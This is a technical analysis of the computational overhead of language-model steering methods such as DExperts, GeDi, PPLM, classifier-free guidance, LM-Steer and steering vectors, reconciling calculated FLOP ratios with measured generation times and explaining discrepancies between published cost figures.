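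The fast discriminator consists mainly of seven d × d matrices. On GPT-2 Large, these have about 11.5 million parameters, or 1.5% of the base model's total. DIRECTOR's head needs more than five times as many because it learns a new row for every token, while the fast discriminator uses GPT-2's existing embeddings.

The number of FLOPs depends heavily on the implementation. Four of the matrices process the hidden state, which takes 13 million FLOPs per token, under 1% of the base model's. The other three process the candidate's embedding. Running them for all 50,257 candidates at every step would take 494 billion FLOPs, about 320 times as many as the base model. But neither the embeddings nor the matrices change during generation, so a program can compute these products once and store them in a table of 193 million numbers. This avoids nearly all of the arithmetic but increases memory use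 by a quarter of GPT-2 Large's size.

The remaining work takes around 14 simple operations per candidate in each of the 1,280 dimensions, or 0.9 billion FLOPs. By this rough count, the total is 1.6 times the base model's. In a test on an A100 GPU with 50 texts at a time, Liu, Wang and colleagues measured 0.077 seconds per token, 2.6 times the 0.030 seconds for plain GPT-2. Memory traffic could explain why the time ratio is higher than the FLOP ratio. If the program writes out each intermediate result in full at 16 bits, each takes 6.4 GB for a batch of 50.

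Much of this work looks avoidable, because the paper's sampling procedure first discards the tokens outside the most likely 90% of GPT-2's distribution, and those tokens don't need scores. With the stored table and 200 candidates, the discriminator would add only about 1% to the FLOPs.

### Classifier-free guidance: running the same weights twice

Classifier-free guidance has the same form as the anti-expert-only version of DExperts, but the base model itself supplies the logits to subtract, by running on a different prompt. The technique comes from image generation. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models, using the formula

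log P̂(token) = log P(token | text) + γ × [log P(token | prompt, text) − log P(token | text)],

followed by rescaling. At γ = 1 this is ordinary generation from the prompt. Above 1, it exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes. Suppose the prompt asks for an enthusiastic review, and "superb" has a probability of 6% with the prompt and 2% without it. At γ = 1.5, its weight before rescaling is 0.02 × 3^1.5, or about 10%.

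The second run can also use a negative prompt, which describes what the text should move away from. For a chatbot, the negative prompt might be the default instructions, so that guidance exaggerates the difference between the default and customized instructions.

Guidance adds no parameters and requires no training. It runs two forward passes of the base model for each generated token, so it uses 2.0× the FLOPs of unguided generation at any model size.

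For a single user, the time ratio can be far below 2× because the program can run both prompts as a batch of two. In Chen's test, a batch of four lengthened each step by 25%, so a batch of two should add less than that on similar hardware. If the program runs the passes one after the other, or if the server is already compute-limited, the time roughly doubles as well.

The second run also needs a key-value cache. The conference version of *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues, 2024) describes the cache as doubling, which is right when the negative prompt is as long as the normal one. When the second run has no prompt, its cache holds little more than the generated text. With a 6,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer, this increases cache memory by about 25%. If the cache doubles, the 80 GB card that could hold about 60 long texts for Mistral-7B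 would hold about 30.

#### Is guidance as good as a model twice the size?

Instead of doubling the FLOPs with guidance, one could run a larger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared these options on nine standard benchmarks, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. They computed the FLOPs for each run, then used a regression to compare guided models with unguided ones of twice the size. They found no statistically significant difference on five of the nine tasks at p = 0.01. Guidance did better on two of the other tasks, and the larger model did better on the remaining two. They conclude that a guided model generally does as well as an unguided one twice as large.

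That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two things are equal, and a strict threshold of 0.01 makes a real difference easier to miss. The benchmarks also measure question answering and sentence completion, not control over sentiment or toxicity.

However, the comparison may be unfair to guidance. The answers in these benchmarks are often only one or two tokens long, and Sanchez and colleagues start the unprompted run at the last token of the prompt, so that run has almost nothing to process. Guidance does double the FLOPs for each generated token, but most of the computation in these tests goes to reading the prompt, so the actual increase was probably much smaller than 2×.

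Either guidance or a model twice the size can use less memory, depending on the number and length of the texts. Doubling LLaMA 2-13B would add 26 GB of weights, whereas guidance adds only a second cache for each text. For four texts of 8,192 tokens each, these second caches take 27 GB. The larger model would also need bigger caches, so guidance would use more memory only with more than four such texts. A busy server with long contexts may well reach that point. Sanchez and colleagues also conclude that the choice depends heavily on sequence length.

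They also report that FUDGE ran 100 times slower than guidance. They attribute this to FUDGE having to run at every step, but guidance does too, so the more likely reason is the number of candidates FUDGE scores each time.

#### Attempts to avoid the second pass

Image generators use guidance routinely, so most recent work on reducing the computation it needs concerns images. Some of this work could also apply to text.

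*Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters* (2025) trains small added layers to imitate the guided output in a single pass. The base model stays frozen, the layers add about 2% to its parameters, and sampling runs twice as fast as with ordinary guidance. The idea does not seem specific to images, and a language model with such layers would need roughly 1.02 times the base model's FLOPs, instead of 2.0 times with ordinary guidance. However, as *Reflective Flow Sampling Enhancement* (2026) points out, distillation removes the separate unprompted run, so techniques that adjust the balance between the two runs no longer work.

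*Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) covers models that produce images token by token, so they are the most similar to language models of those discussed here. The prompted pass already computes attention weights, which determine how strongly the newest token attends to each earlier one. The method sets the weights for the prompt to zero, rescales the rest and reuses them instead of calculating a separate set. Applied to about half the layers, this saves around 25% of the attention-related FLOPs with little loss of quality. The saving on total FLOPs is smaller because attention is only part of a forward pass.

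*P-Guide* (Peng and Gao, 2026) cuts latency by about half by adjusting the random starting point from which its model develops a sample. Left-to-right text generation has no such starting point, so the method doesn't transfer. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) examines when guidance becomes unnecessary in text generation, but for masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. An ordinary language model could also stop guidance early. Guiding only the first 50 tokens of a 200-token answer would bring the average to 1.25× in FLOPs, though the later text might not keep the attribute.

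Sanchez and colleagues note that Hugging Face's library and llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, both include guidance. Even so, *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) describes guidance as not widely adopted for running large language models. That paper instead compares prompts during training, so the second pass adds computation once rather than for every answer.

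### LM-Steer: one matrix at the output

DIRECTOR learns a second output matrix. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, get by with a transformation of the first. A token's normal logit is c·e, the dot product of the final hidden state c and the token's output embedding e, which is its row in the output matrix. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces every e with

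(I + εW)e,

where I is the identity matrix, W is a learned d × d matrix and ε sets the strength and direction. The new logit is c·e + ε(c·We). If W has learned to pick out the directions in which insults differ from polite words, the second term lowers the logits of insults and leaves most other tokens nearly unchanged. Reversing the sign of ε steers the other way.

For GPT-2 Large, W has 1,280 × 1,280 = 1,638,400 entries. These are the 1.6 million parameters that Han and colleagues report, and they equal 0.2% of the model's 774 million parameters.

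Han and colleagues' implementation transforms c instead of the 50,257 embeddings, which gives the same logits. There is only one c per token, so this takes one d × d multiplication, or 2 × 1,638,400 ≈ 3.3 million FLOPs. That is 0.2% of the base model's 1.55 billion FLOPs per token. Applying the formula literally, by transforming every embedding at every step, would take 165 billion FLOPs per token, more than a hundred times the base model's own work.

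In a transformer with L layers of width d and about 12d² weights per layer, the overhead is roughly 1/(12L) of the base model, regardless of d. For LLaMA 65B, which has 80 layers, this is about 0.1%.

A developer can avoid the 0.2% extra arithmetic by folding W into the output matrix, which means transforming all the embeddings once and saving the result. This takes 165 billion FLOPs, about as many as generating a hundred tokens, and generation then takes exactly as many FLOPs as it does without steering. However, GPT-2, like many models, uses a single matrix both to look up the input tokens and to compute the output logits, so overwriting it would also change how the model reads its input. The steered output matrix therefore has to be a separate copy, which adds 64 million parameters in memory, or 8.3%. Each attribute and each value of ε would also need its own copy, so for most purposes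 the extra arithmetic is preferable.

During training, Han and colleagues add a second matrix of the same size to absorb the general difference between their training examples and ordinary text, which brings the trained parameters to about 3.3 million. The second matrix need not slow generation, because a program can add the two together beforehand. Matrices for sentiment and toxicity can likewise be added into a single d × d matrix, so steering both attributes takes no more FLOPs than steering one.

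Han and colleagues measured a decoding time of 1.24 times the base model's, far more than 0.2% extra arithmetic would suggest.

### Steering vectors and low-rank adapters

A steering vector is an even smaller edit. At one middle layer, the program adds a fixed vector w, scaled by a strength α, to the hidden state: h ← h + αw. On GPT-2 Large, this takes 1,280 parameters and at most 2,560 FLOPs per token, or 0.0002% of a forward pass. If the layer already adds a learned constant to its output, as GPT-2's layers do, the developer can fold αw into that constant and add no arithmetic. LLaMA's layers have no such constants, so the program still has to do the addition.

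Han and colleagues point out that adding a vector to the final hidden state has much the same effect as a fixed list of word penalties and bonuses, because it changes a given token's logit by the same amount in every context. An edit in a middle layer passes through the remaining layers, so its effect on the next token can depend on the context.

Low-rank adapters, often called LoRA after the best-known method, change the model's weight matrices. For a matrix M of size d × d, training produces a d × r matrix B and an r × d matrix A, with r much smaller than d, and the layer computes Mx + B(Ax) instead of Mx. This adds 2dr parameters and 4dr FLOPs per token. A rank-8 adapter on two of the attention matrices in every layer of GPT-2 Large has 1.5 million parameters, about as many as LM-Steer. Developers often use larger adapters. The one that Han and colleagues trained for comparison had 18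 million parameters, or 2.3% of the model, and adds about 2.3% to the FLOPs.

An unmerged adapter can add more time than this. A rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter model needs 128 extra small matrix multiplications. If each runs as a separate kernel and loses the 5 microseconds that Spector and colleagues assume, together they add 0.64 milliseconds to every token. That is 15% of the 4.2 milliseconds needed to read the weights on an H100, although the adapter adds only 0.06% to the FLOPs. It would be about 4% of the 14.8 milliseconds per token that Chen measured for a model of this size, and a program that combines kernels would lose less.

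Merging the adapter into the base model avoids the added latency and memory. The developer computes M + BA once and stores it in place of M. But every request to the merged model then gets the same steering. Unmerged adapters let requests with different attributes share one base model, which matters mainly to operators who serve many adapters together.

### Learned and written prompts

A soft prompt is a short series of learned vectors that the program places before the text, like the embeddings of extra tokens. Twenty such vectors for GPT-2 Large have 20 × 1,280 = 25,600 parameters. Prefix-tuning, a similar method, learns the keys and values for every layer directly. With three positions, it has 3 × 2 × 36 × 1,280, or about 276,000, parameters. Liu, Wang and colleagues used a prefix of this length as a baseline and measured 0.030 seconds per token, the same as for plain GPT-2.

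A written prompt, such as "Reply politely and avoid insults", has no trained parameters. While the model is generating, both kinds of prompt add work in the same place: each new token has to attend to p more positions. This takes about 4pd FLOPs per layer, or p/6d of a forward pass. (The correction that Deng and Raffel use, n/12d, is half as large, which is right on average for a context that grows from nothing to n tokens. A steering prompt is there in full from the start.)

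The calculated overheads of these lighter methods for GPT-2 Large are as follows. Memory figures assume 16 bits per number, and the memory listed for prompts is required for each text being generated.

| Method | Trained parameters | Extra memory | Extra FLOPs per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer, applied to the hidden state | 1.6 million | 3.3 MB | 0.2% |
| LM-Steer, folded into a separate output matrix | 1.6 million | 129 MB | none |
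| Steering vector at one layer | 1,280 | 2.6 KB | 0.0002% |
| Rank-8 adapter, unmerged | 1.5 million | 2.9 MB | 0.2% |
| Rank-8 adapter, merged | 1.5 million | none | none |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 25,600 | 3.7 MB | 0.2% |
| Written prompt, 50 tokens | none | 9.2 MB | 0.6% |
| Written prompt, 400 tokens | none | 74 MB | 4.8% |

Written prompts appear to add a lot of overhead in this comparison, but GPT-2 Large is a small model with a short context. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, a blog post from Stanford, argues that prompts add almost no overhead on current models and that papers on steering vectors shouldn't present low overhead as an advantage over prompting. Wu's main argument is that a steering prompt of x tokens in a total context of C tokens takes up x/C of the cache, whatever the model. Wu puts the overhead of a 50- to 400-token prompt at under 5% once the context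 exceeds a few thousand tokens.

A steering prompt's share of the cache shrinks as the context grows, and short prompts reach a small share sooner. The share falls to about 5% at a context of 1,000 tokens for a 50-token prompt, 2,000 for a 100-token prompt and 8,000 for a 400-token prompt. At 16,000 tokens, the 400-token prompt still takes up 2.5%. The share is much larger in short conversations. If the user and the model have exchanged 500 tokens, a 400-token steering prompt adds 80% to the cache.

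Wu's post gives the extra computation for a 400-token prompt in a context of 16,000 tokens as 0.001% in one place and 0.06% in another, but counting the attention work in full gives about 1% for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The post also assumes that each layer stores 64 numbers per token for the keys and 64 for the values, when this model stores 4,096 of each. This makes the assumed cache 64 times too small and the memory overheads of the alternatives to prompting 64 times too large. With a cache of the right size, a steering vector adds about 0.0004% at 4,096 tokens rather than 0.02%, and a rank-8 adapter on a single matrix adds 0.006% rather than 0.39%. The advantage of vectors over prompts is therefore larger than the post suggests, but all of these percentages are small enough that Wu's practical advice holds for long contexts.

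The calculation also leaves out processing the prompt. Before generating the first token of the answer, the model has to process all 400 tokens of the steering prompt, which takes as many FLOPs as generating 400 tokens, apart from the output layer. For a 100-token question and a 200-token answer, the model processes about 300 tokens without steering and about 700 with the prompt. The whole response then takes 2.3× as many FLOPs as it would without steering, more than the 2.0× for classifier-free guidance.

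The user would hardly notice the added delay, because the model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 400 tokens take 5.6 trillion FLOPs, or about 6 milliseconds on an H100 at full speed, which is not much longer than generating a single token. After that, reading the prompt's cached keys and values adds around 0.06 milliseconds, or 1.5%, per generated token. An operator who puts the same steering prompt at the start of every request can also process it once and reuse the stored keys and values, which removes most of the 2.3×.

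## Measured generation times on GPT-2

Few researchers have timed steering methods side by side on real hardware, and later papers still draw on a handful of results published between 2020 and 2024. All of these used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model family, or models built the same way. The largest has 1.5 billion parameters. The timings are mainly of historical interest, but recent research on steering still uses GPT-2. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses GPT-2 Large and compares its method with PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists toxicity scores for three of those methods that exactly match the 2021 DExperts results. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) reruns GeDi on GPT-2 XL.

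Krause and colleagues timed GeDi against PPLM, and Liu and colleagues timed DExperts against both. *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) timed those three methods and its own, which steers with about ten learned prompt vectors. The other two studies involve diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) presents a language model that produces a whole text this way. *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*, or DGLM (Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues, 2024), uses diffusion only to plan the continuation, producing a vector that represents it and giving that vector to GPT-2 as a soft prompt.

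| Study | Base model | Tokens generated | GPU used for timing | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | not stated | not stated |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | up to 20 | one Quadro 6000 | not stated |
| Zhang and Song | GPT-2 Large | 20 | one A6000 | not stated |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2 Small architecture | 64 | not stated | one text for PPLM, batches for the others |
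| Lovelace and colleagues | GPT-2 | 32 to 256 | not stated | not stated |

The next table converts the results to cost ratios in time. Times are per text unless the table gives another unit.

| Method | Study | Steered time | Base model's time | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisCup | Zhang and Song | 0.94 s | 0.78 s | 1.2× |
| GeDi | Krause and colleagues | 0.095 s per token | 0.060 s per token | 1.6× |
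| GeDi | Zhang and Song | 1.86 s | 0.78 s | 2.4× |
| GeDi | Liu and colleagues | 0.276 s | 0.094 s | 2.9× |
| DExperts, two GPT-2 Small | Liu and colleagues | 0.186 s | 0.094 s | 2.0× |
| DExperts, two GPT-2 Medium | Liu and colleagues | 0.240 s | 0.094 s | 2.6× |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | Liu and colleagues | 0.248 s | 0.094 s | 2.6× |
| DExperts, two GPT-2 Large | Zhang and Song | 2.54 s | 0.78 s | 3.3× |
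| DExperts, two GPT-2 Large | Liu and colleagues | 0.334 s | 0.094 s | 3.6× |
| DGLM | Lovelace and colleagues | not stated | not stated | 7.4× at 32 tokens, 1.7× at 256 |
| FUDGE | Li and colleagues | 50 s for 50 texts | about 0.9 s for 50 texts (inferred) | about 60× |
| Diffusion-LM | Li and colleagues | 80 s for 50 texts | about 0.9 s for 50 texts (inferred) | about 90× |
| PPLM | Zhang and Song | 37.39 s | 0.78 s | 48× |
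| PPLM | Krause and colleagues | 3.116 s per token | 0.060 s per token | 52× |
| PPLM, 30 updates per token | Li and colleagues | 96 s | at most 0.9 s (inferred) | at least 110× |
| PPLM | Liu and colleagues | 25.39 s | 0.094 s | 270× |

Some figures are inferred because Li and colleagues don't give a time in seconds for their base model. They report that Diffusion-LM takes about a minute to write 50 unsteered texts in 2,000 steps, which suggests about 6 seconds in 200 steps. They also report that, at 200 steps, Diffusion-LM is seven times slower than an ordinary language model, so the ordinary model would take about 0.9 seconds to write 50 texts. Ratios based on this estimate are rough.

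### Helper models and the code around them

GeDi's measured slowdown on GPT-2 XL is 1.6×, close to the 1.46× calculated from FLOPs. On GPT-2 Large, the measured slowdowns for GeDi and DExperts are all higher than the calculated ones. For example, two small experts add a calculated 24% to the FLOPs, but they doubled the generation time.

The anti-expert-only version of DExperts runs one additional GPT-2 Large, and the full version runs two. Adding the first model increased generation time by 0.154 seconds per text. Adding the second increased it by 0.086 seconds, close to the 0.094 seconds that the base model needs by itself. About 0.068 seconds of the first increase therefore seems to come from something other than running the models, presumably the rest of the program, which has to filter and combine the logits at every step.

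Subtracting those 0.068 seconds from each DExperts time brings the measurements into line with the arithmetic:

| DExperts version | Measured time ratio | After subtracting 0.068 s | Calculated FLOP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-2 Small | 2.0× | 1.26× | 1.24× |
| Two GPT-2 Medium | 2.6× | 1.83× | 1.85× |
| Anti-expert only | 2.6× | 1.91× | 2.0× |
| Two GPT-2 Large | 3.6× | 2.83× | 3.0× |

The small and medium versions test the estimate of 0.068 seconds, which came from the other two versions, and they agree to within 2%. The FLOP count predicted the time spent in the models rather well, but it did not include a fixed amount of surrounding work equal to 72% of the base model's time. Better code might remove much of that work.

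Liu and colleagues conclude that DExperts is more efficient than GeDi when both use GPT-2 Medium as the helper, at 0.240 seconds against 0.276. This is true of the two programs they ran, but it's weak evidence about the methods, because both run GPT-2 Medium twice per token. The difference probably comes from the surrounding code, which has more steps in GeDi. With two large experts, DExperts was slower than GeDi in both studies that timed them, by 21% and 37%.

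### PPLM and gradient updates

PPLM is the slowest method in all of these comparisons. At the per-token times Krause and colleagues report, generating a 256-token text on GPT-2 XL takes 15 seconds with the base model, 24 seconds with GeDi and 13 minutes with PPLM.

Counting passes gives PPLM a ratio of 32× for ten updates per token, or up to 62× if the classifier needs the look-ahead pass. The measured ratios of 48× and 52× fall within that range. The 270× ratio is far above it, mostly because the base model ran about eight times faster in that study than in Zhang and Song's test. PPLM's own times were closer, at 25 and 37 seconds respectively.

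PPLM's generation time relative to the base model is therefore uncertain, but its rank among the steering methods is much less uncertain. PPLM took 20, 33 and 92 times as long as GeDi in the three studies that timed both, and 15 and 76 times as long as DExperts with large experts.

Three further comparisons pair PPLM with FUDGE. *Mix and Match* (2022) reports 16 seconds for PPLM and 0.4 seconds for FUDGE at 20 tokens, a factor of 40. *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs* (2022) reports 3,182 seconds for PPLM and 36.1 for FUDGE, a factor of 88. In Li and colleagues' test, 50 texts took about 80 minutes with PPLM and 50 seconds with FUDGE, a factor of 96. That last gap is partly due to the set-up, because PPLM generated one text at a time with 30 updates per token while FUDGE ran in batches. Even so, six studies with different code all found PPLM 10 to 100 times slower than the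 methods that only adjust logits, so that ordering is very unlikely to be wrong.

The system in *Mix and Match* is slow even though it doesn't use gradients. It writes by repeatedly sampling changes to a whole text, and it took 8 seconds to generate 20 tokens with code that the paper describes as unoptimized. That is half of PPLM's time and twenty times FUDGE's.

PPLM's slowness also limited how thoroughly researchers could test it. Liu and colleagues evaluated most methods on 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each. At their measured speeds, one GPU would need about 6.5 hours for the base model, 23 hours for DExperts with large experts and 73 days for PPLM. They tested PPLM on a tenth of the prompts, which would still take one GPU about a week. They chose its step size and number of updates using only twenty prompts, and they didn't have enough computing time to repeat the search for sentiment.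 PPLM's poor sentiment scores in that paper may partly reflect settings chosen for a different task.

### FUDGE and Diffusion-LM

None of these studies timed FUDGE directly against an unsteered GPT-2. The ratio of about 60× relies on the inferred base time and is higher than the 8.7× and 38× that Arora and colleagues measured on BlenderBot. In Li and colleagues' test, FUDGE makes 200 classifier calls for each token. The calls can run in parallel, but they use GPU memory, which sometimes leaves room for fewer texts in a batch.

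The added computation also depends on the classifier. Zhang and Song built a version of FUDGE that uses GPT-2 Small to score 70 candidates per token, but left it out of their timings. Based on the FLOP figures Deng and Raffel used, this version would need about 9.4 times the computation of the base model, GPT-2 Large.

Diffusion-LM's ratio of about 90× isn't directly comparable with the others, because developers can't add the method to an existing language model and must train a diffusion model to use instead. With 200 steps and three gradient updates per step, the diffusion model took 80 seconds to generate 50 steered texts, compared with an inferred 6 seconds or so for 50 unsteered ones. Li and colleagues list slow decoding among the model's drawbacks.

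### Costs that come once per text

GeDi, DExperts and PPLM do extra work at every token. DGLM does nearly all of its extra work before the first token, so its ratio falls as the text gets longer. Lovelace and colleagues measured 7.4× at 32 tokens, 4.4× at 64, 2.6× at 128 and 1.7× at 256.

If planning takes as long as generating F tokens with the base model, the ratio for a text of n tokens is 1 + F/n. The four measurements give F values of 205, 218, 205 and 179, so planning takes about as long as generating 200 tokens. With F at 200, the ratio would be about 11× for the 20-token texts in the DExperts tests and 1.2× for a text of 1,000 tokens. The whole delay comes before the first word, so a user who reads the answer as it appears would notice it more than the same delay spread over the text.

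Lovelace and colleagues conclude that DGLM has less overhead than earlier methods once texts reach a modest length. Its slowdown would drop below DExperts' 3.6× at about 80 tokens and below GeDi's 2.9× at about 110. But they took the 3.6× and 2.9× from Liu and colleagues, who measured them on texts of at most 20 tokens, and they didn't time the older methods again. At 256 tokens, Krause and colleagues had measured 1.6× for GeDi, slightly less than DGLM's 1.7×. Their base model was larger, which favours GeDi, so this comparison doesn't establish which method has less overhead either. DGLM also requires a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 that can use the planning vector, and a separate text encoder to process the prompt.

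DisCup's 1.2× slowdown may also come from a one-time delay. Its learned vectors add 0.16 seconds to a 20-token text, which is the time the base model takes to generate four tokens. Processing ten extra positions in parallel should take less than that, and Liu, Wang and colleagues measured no added time for a learned prefix of three positions. Zhang and Song timed only one text length. For a 200-token text, the overhead would be about 2% if the 0.16 seconds is a start-up delay, but the ratio would stay at 1.2× if the delay grows with each token.

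### Longer texts, faster software and larger models

Twenty tokens is roughly one sentence. The prompts in the DExperts sentiment tests were only four to ten tokens long, so the key-value caches stayed very small. These timings don't measure what happens when a long conversation fills the GPU's memory with caches for two or three models. The 256-token texts are closer in length to a normal chatbot answer, but GPT-2 can't process more than 1,024 tokens at once.

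In Zhang and Song's test, the unsteered GPT-2 Large took 39 milliseconds per token on an A6000. Siavashi and colleagues measured 5.27 milliseconds for Llama-3-8B, a model ten times larger, on a chip with more than four times the memory bandwidth. The extra bandwidth explains part of the gap, but by bandwidth alone the larger model should still have been slower. Most of the 39 milliseconds therefore probably went to software delays. Faster serving software would shorten the base model's time and perhaps the helper models' time too, so the ratio of steered to unsteered time could rise or fall. For example, if the models in DExperts ran twice as fast but the 0.068 seconds of surrounding work stayed the same, the ratio for two small experts would rise from 2.0× to about 2.7×.

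GeDi's ratio is lower on GPT-2 XL than on GPT-2 Large, as expected from the FLOP counts. But the XL test also used much longer texts and possibly a different GPU, so the difference can't be attributed to model size alone.

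## Why published cost figures disagree

PPLM, which steers by making gradient updates to the base model's cache, has at least four published cost figures. Deng and Raffel put its cost at 4 times that of the base model. The generation times in three other papers work out to 48, 52 and 270 times the base model's.

| Source | Cost ratio for PPLM | What it counts | Updates per token | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
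| Deng and Raffel | 4.0× | FLOPs, calculated | 1 | GPT-2 Large |
| Zhang and Song | 48× | time, measured | 10, if they kept the settings they cite | GPT-2 Large |
| Krause and colleagues | 52× | time, measured | 10 | GPT-2 XL |
| Liu and colleagues | 270× | time, measured | 10 | GPT-2 Large |

The highest figure is 67 times the lowest, although all four describe the same algorithm on models from the same family.

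### PPLM from 4× to 270×

The 4× figure is low because Deng and Raffel count only one update per token. The same kind of count gives 32× for ten updates, so this assumption accounts for a factor of eight.

The classifier can nearly double the count again. Liu and colleagues' appendix lists a horizon length of 1 for PPLM, which in PPLM's program means one look-ahead pass per update. Including that pass and its gradient raises the count to 62×, or to 42× if the program skips the gradients for the weights. The measured 48× and 52× lie between the two.

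FLOPs and time agree unusually well here because nearly all of PPLM's extra work is more passes through the base model. Anything that slows down a pass, such as the pauses between kernels, affects the steered and unsteered runs alike and largely cancels out of the ratio. For the same reason, the choice of base model has little effect on the ratio, which is similar for GPT-2 XL and GPT-2 Large.

Zhang and Song came close to repeating the test behind the remaining figure, 270×. They used the same base model and text length, and for PPLM they followed Liu and colleagues' settings and pointed to their released code. PPLM's times differed by a factor of only 1.5 between the two tests, while the base model's differed by a factor of 8.3, so most of the disagreement comes from the times measured for plain GPT-2. A faster GPU can't be the reason, because the base model was slower on the newer card.

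Batching probably explains the difference between the times reported by Liu and colleagues and by Zhang and Song. Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for every prompt and reported the time per continuation, which falls sharply when several texts are generated in the same passes. With steps as long as those in Zhang and Song's test, a batch of eight would take 0.098 seconds per text, close to the 0.094 seconds that Liu and colleagues report.

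The card's memory speed also suggests that the weights were stored at 16 bits. If the card was a Quadro RTX 6000, which can read about 672 GB per second, reading GPT-2 Large's weights once takes 4.6 milliseconds at 32 bits per weight. The base model took 4.7 milliseconds per token, so a program handling one text at a time would have needed 98% of the memory bandwidth, which is very unlikely for research code. At 16 bits it would have needed about half, as much as specialized serving software used in Spector and colleagues' test of a similarly small model. This is only an inference, because Liu and colleagues don't state a batch size.

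| Change | PPLM's ratio after the change | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| One update per token, in FLOPs | 4× | |
| Ten updates | 32× | 8 |
| A look-ahead pass in every update | 62× | 1.9 |
| Measured time, probably against a batched base model | 270× | 4.4 |

If the base model ran in batches and PPLM didn't, then 270× is a fair figure for an operator who can batch only the base model. It's a poor guide for a single user, who would wait about 50 times as long with PPLM as without steering. Li and colleagues made the same kind of uneven comparison but disclosed it.

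PPLM's settings can change the ratio even more than these four papers suggest. Liu and colleagues tried up to 60 updates per token before choosing ten, and 60 would raise the FLOPs ratio to between 182× and 362×, depending on the look-ahead pass.

### DExperts: arithmetic, layers and time

DExperts' measured ratios are also higher than the calculated ones, and the gap is widest with the smallest experts.

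Small models have many layers relative to the arithmetic they do. GPT-2 Small needs only 12% of GPT-2 Large's FLOPs but has a third as many layers, 12 compared with 36. Layers must run in order, and each launches about the same number of kernels however narrow it is. If launching kernels accounts for most of the running time, a layer of GPT-2 Small takes nearly as long as a layer of GPT-2 Large. Two small experts would then add 24 layers to the base model's 36, and running all 60 in order would take about 60/36, or 1.67×, as long as running the base model alone.

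None of the papers makes this calculation. The table below compares it with the times that Liu and colleagues measured.

| DExperts version, with GPT-2 Large | FLOP ratio | Layers run in sequence | Layer ratio | Measured time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-2 Small | 1.24× | 60 | 1.67× | 1.98× |
| Two GPT-2 Medium | 1.85× | 84 | 2.33× | 2.55× |
| Anti-expert only | 2.0× | 72 | 2.0× | 2.64× |
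| Two GPT-2 Large | 3.0× | 108 | 3.0× | 3.55× |

For the small experts, the layer ratio is 16% below the measured ratio and the FLOP ratio is 37% below it. For the medium experts, they are 9% and 27% below. For the large experts, the layer and FLOP ratios are identical because all three models have the same shape.

The anti-expert-only version doesn't fit this explanation. It has fewer layers than the version with two medium experts, so it should be faster, but it was slightly slower. FLOP counts predict the correct order. Adding the fixed 0.068 seconds of surrounding work to the time predicted from FLOPs also fits all four rows better than layer counts do. So layer counts are probably not the main reason for the gap in this test.

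Batching might explain why. When a program processes several texts together, each layer has more arithmetic to do and the launch time matters less. Layer counts should work best with one text at a time, but the other tests don't settle the matter:

- Krause and colleagues ran GeDi, whose helper is a GPT-2 Medium, on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Layers predict 1.5×, FLOPs predict 1.41× by the count used in the table (1.46× from the models' total parameters), and the measured ratio was 1.58×.
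- Zhang and Song measured 2.4× for GeDi on GPT-2 Large. Layers predict 2.33× if the two labels run one after the other, but only 1.67× if they run together, as Krause and colleagues describe. FLOPs predict 1.85×.

In all of these tests, the measured ratio was higher than both predictions. For research code, the larger prediction is therefore a sensible lower bound. A developer could have worked it out in a minute and known to expect a pair of small experts to add at least 67% to the waiting time, rather than the 24% estimated from the FLOP count.

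Summaries can also understate the slowdown. Liu and colleagues write that DExperts takes two to three times as long as the base model, but by their own timings it takes 3.55 times as long with large experts.

### A cost table from several sources

The 270× for PPLM also appears in two later papers. Lovelace and colleagues list it as 270.1× and give its source. The other paper presents LM-Steer, which multiplies the final hidden state by a learned matrix. The paper's first version, *LM-Switch* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023), claims "little extra time overhead" and at most 1% of the baselines' parameters. The later version has a table of decoding times relative to the base model, and some of its ratios resemble previously published ones.

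| Method | Time ratio in the LM-Steer paper | Ratio from Liu and colleagues' times |
|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 1.24 | not tested |
| DExperts | 1.98 | 0.186 / 0.094 = 1.98 |
| GeDi | 2.94 | 0.276 / 0.094 = 2.94 |
| CTRL | 3.79 | not timed |
| MuCoLa | 24.03 | not timed |
| PPLM | 270.11 | 25.39 / 0.094 = 270.11 |

(CTRL is a separate language model trained to follow attribute labels. MuCoLa treats writing as an optimization problem and searches for text that satisfies a classifier.)

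Han and colleagues report using a single V100, and Liu and colleagues used a Quadro 6000. Two separate tests on different GPUs are very unlikely to both produce 270.11. The three figures almost certainly come from the 2021 test, but the LM-Steer paper gives no source for the ratios in its main text or appendices, so nobody can be certain without asking. The ratios for CTRL and MuCoLa must come from somewhere else.

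Reusing old timings is reasonable if the reader knows about it. The bigger problem is that the table's parameter counts and times come from different set-ups. For DExperts, it lists 355 million parameters, the size of one GPT-2 Medium, but the 1.98× time is for two GPT-2 Small models, which total 248 million. Two GPT-2 Medium models total 710 million and took 2.55 times as long as the base model.

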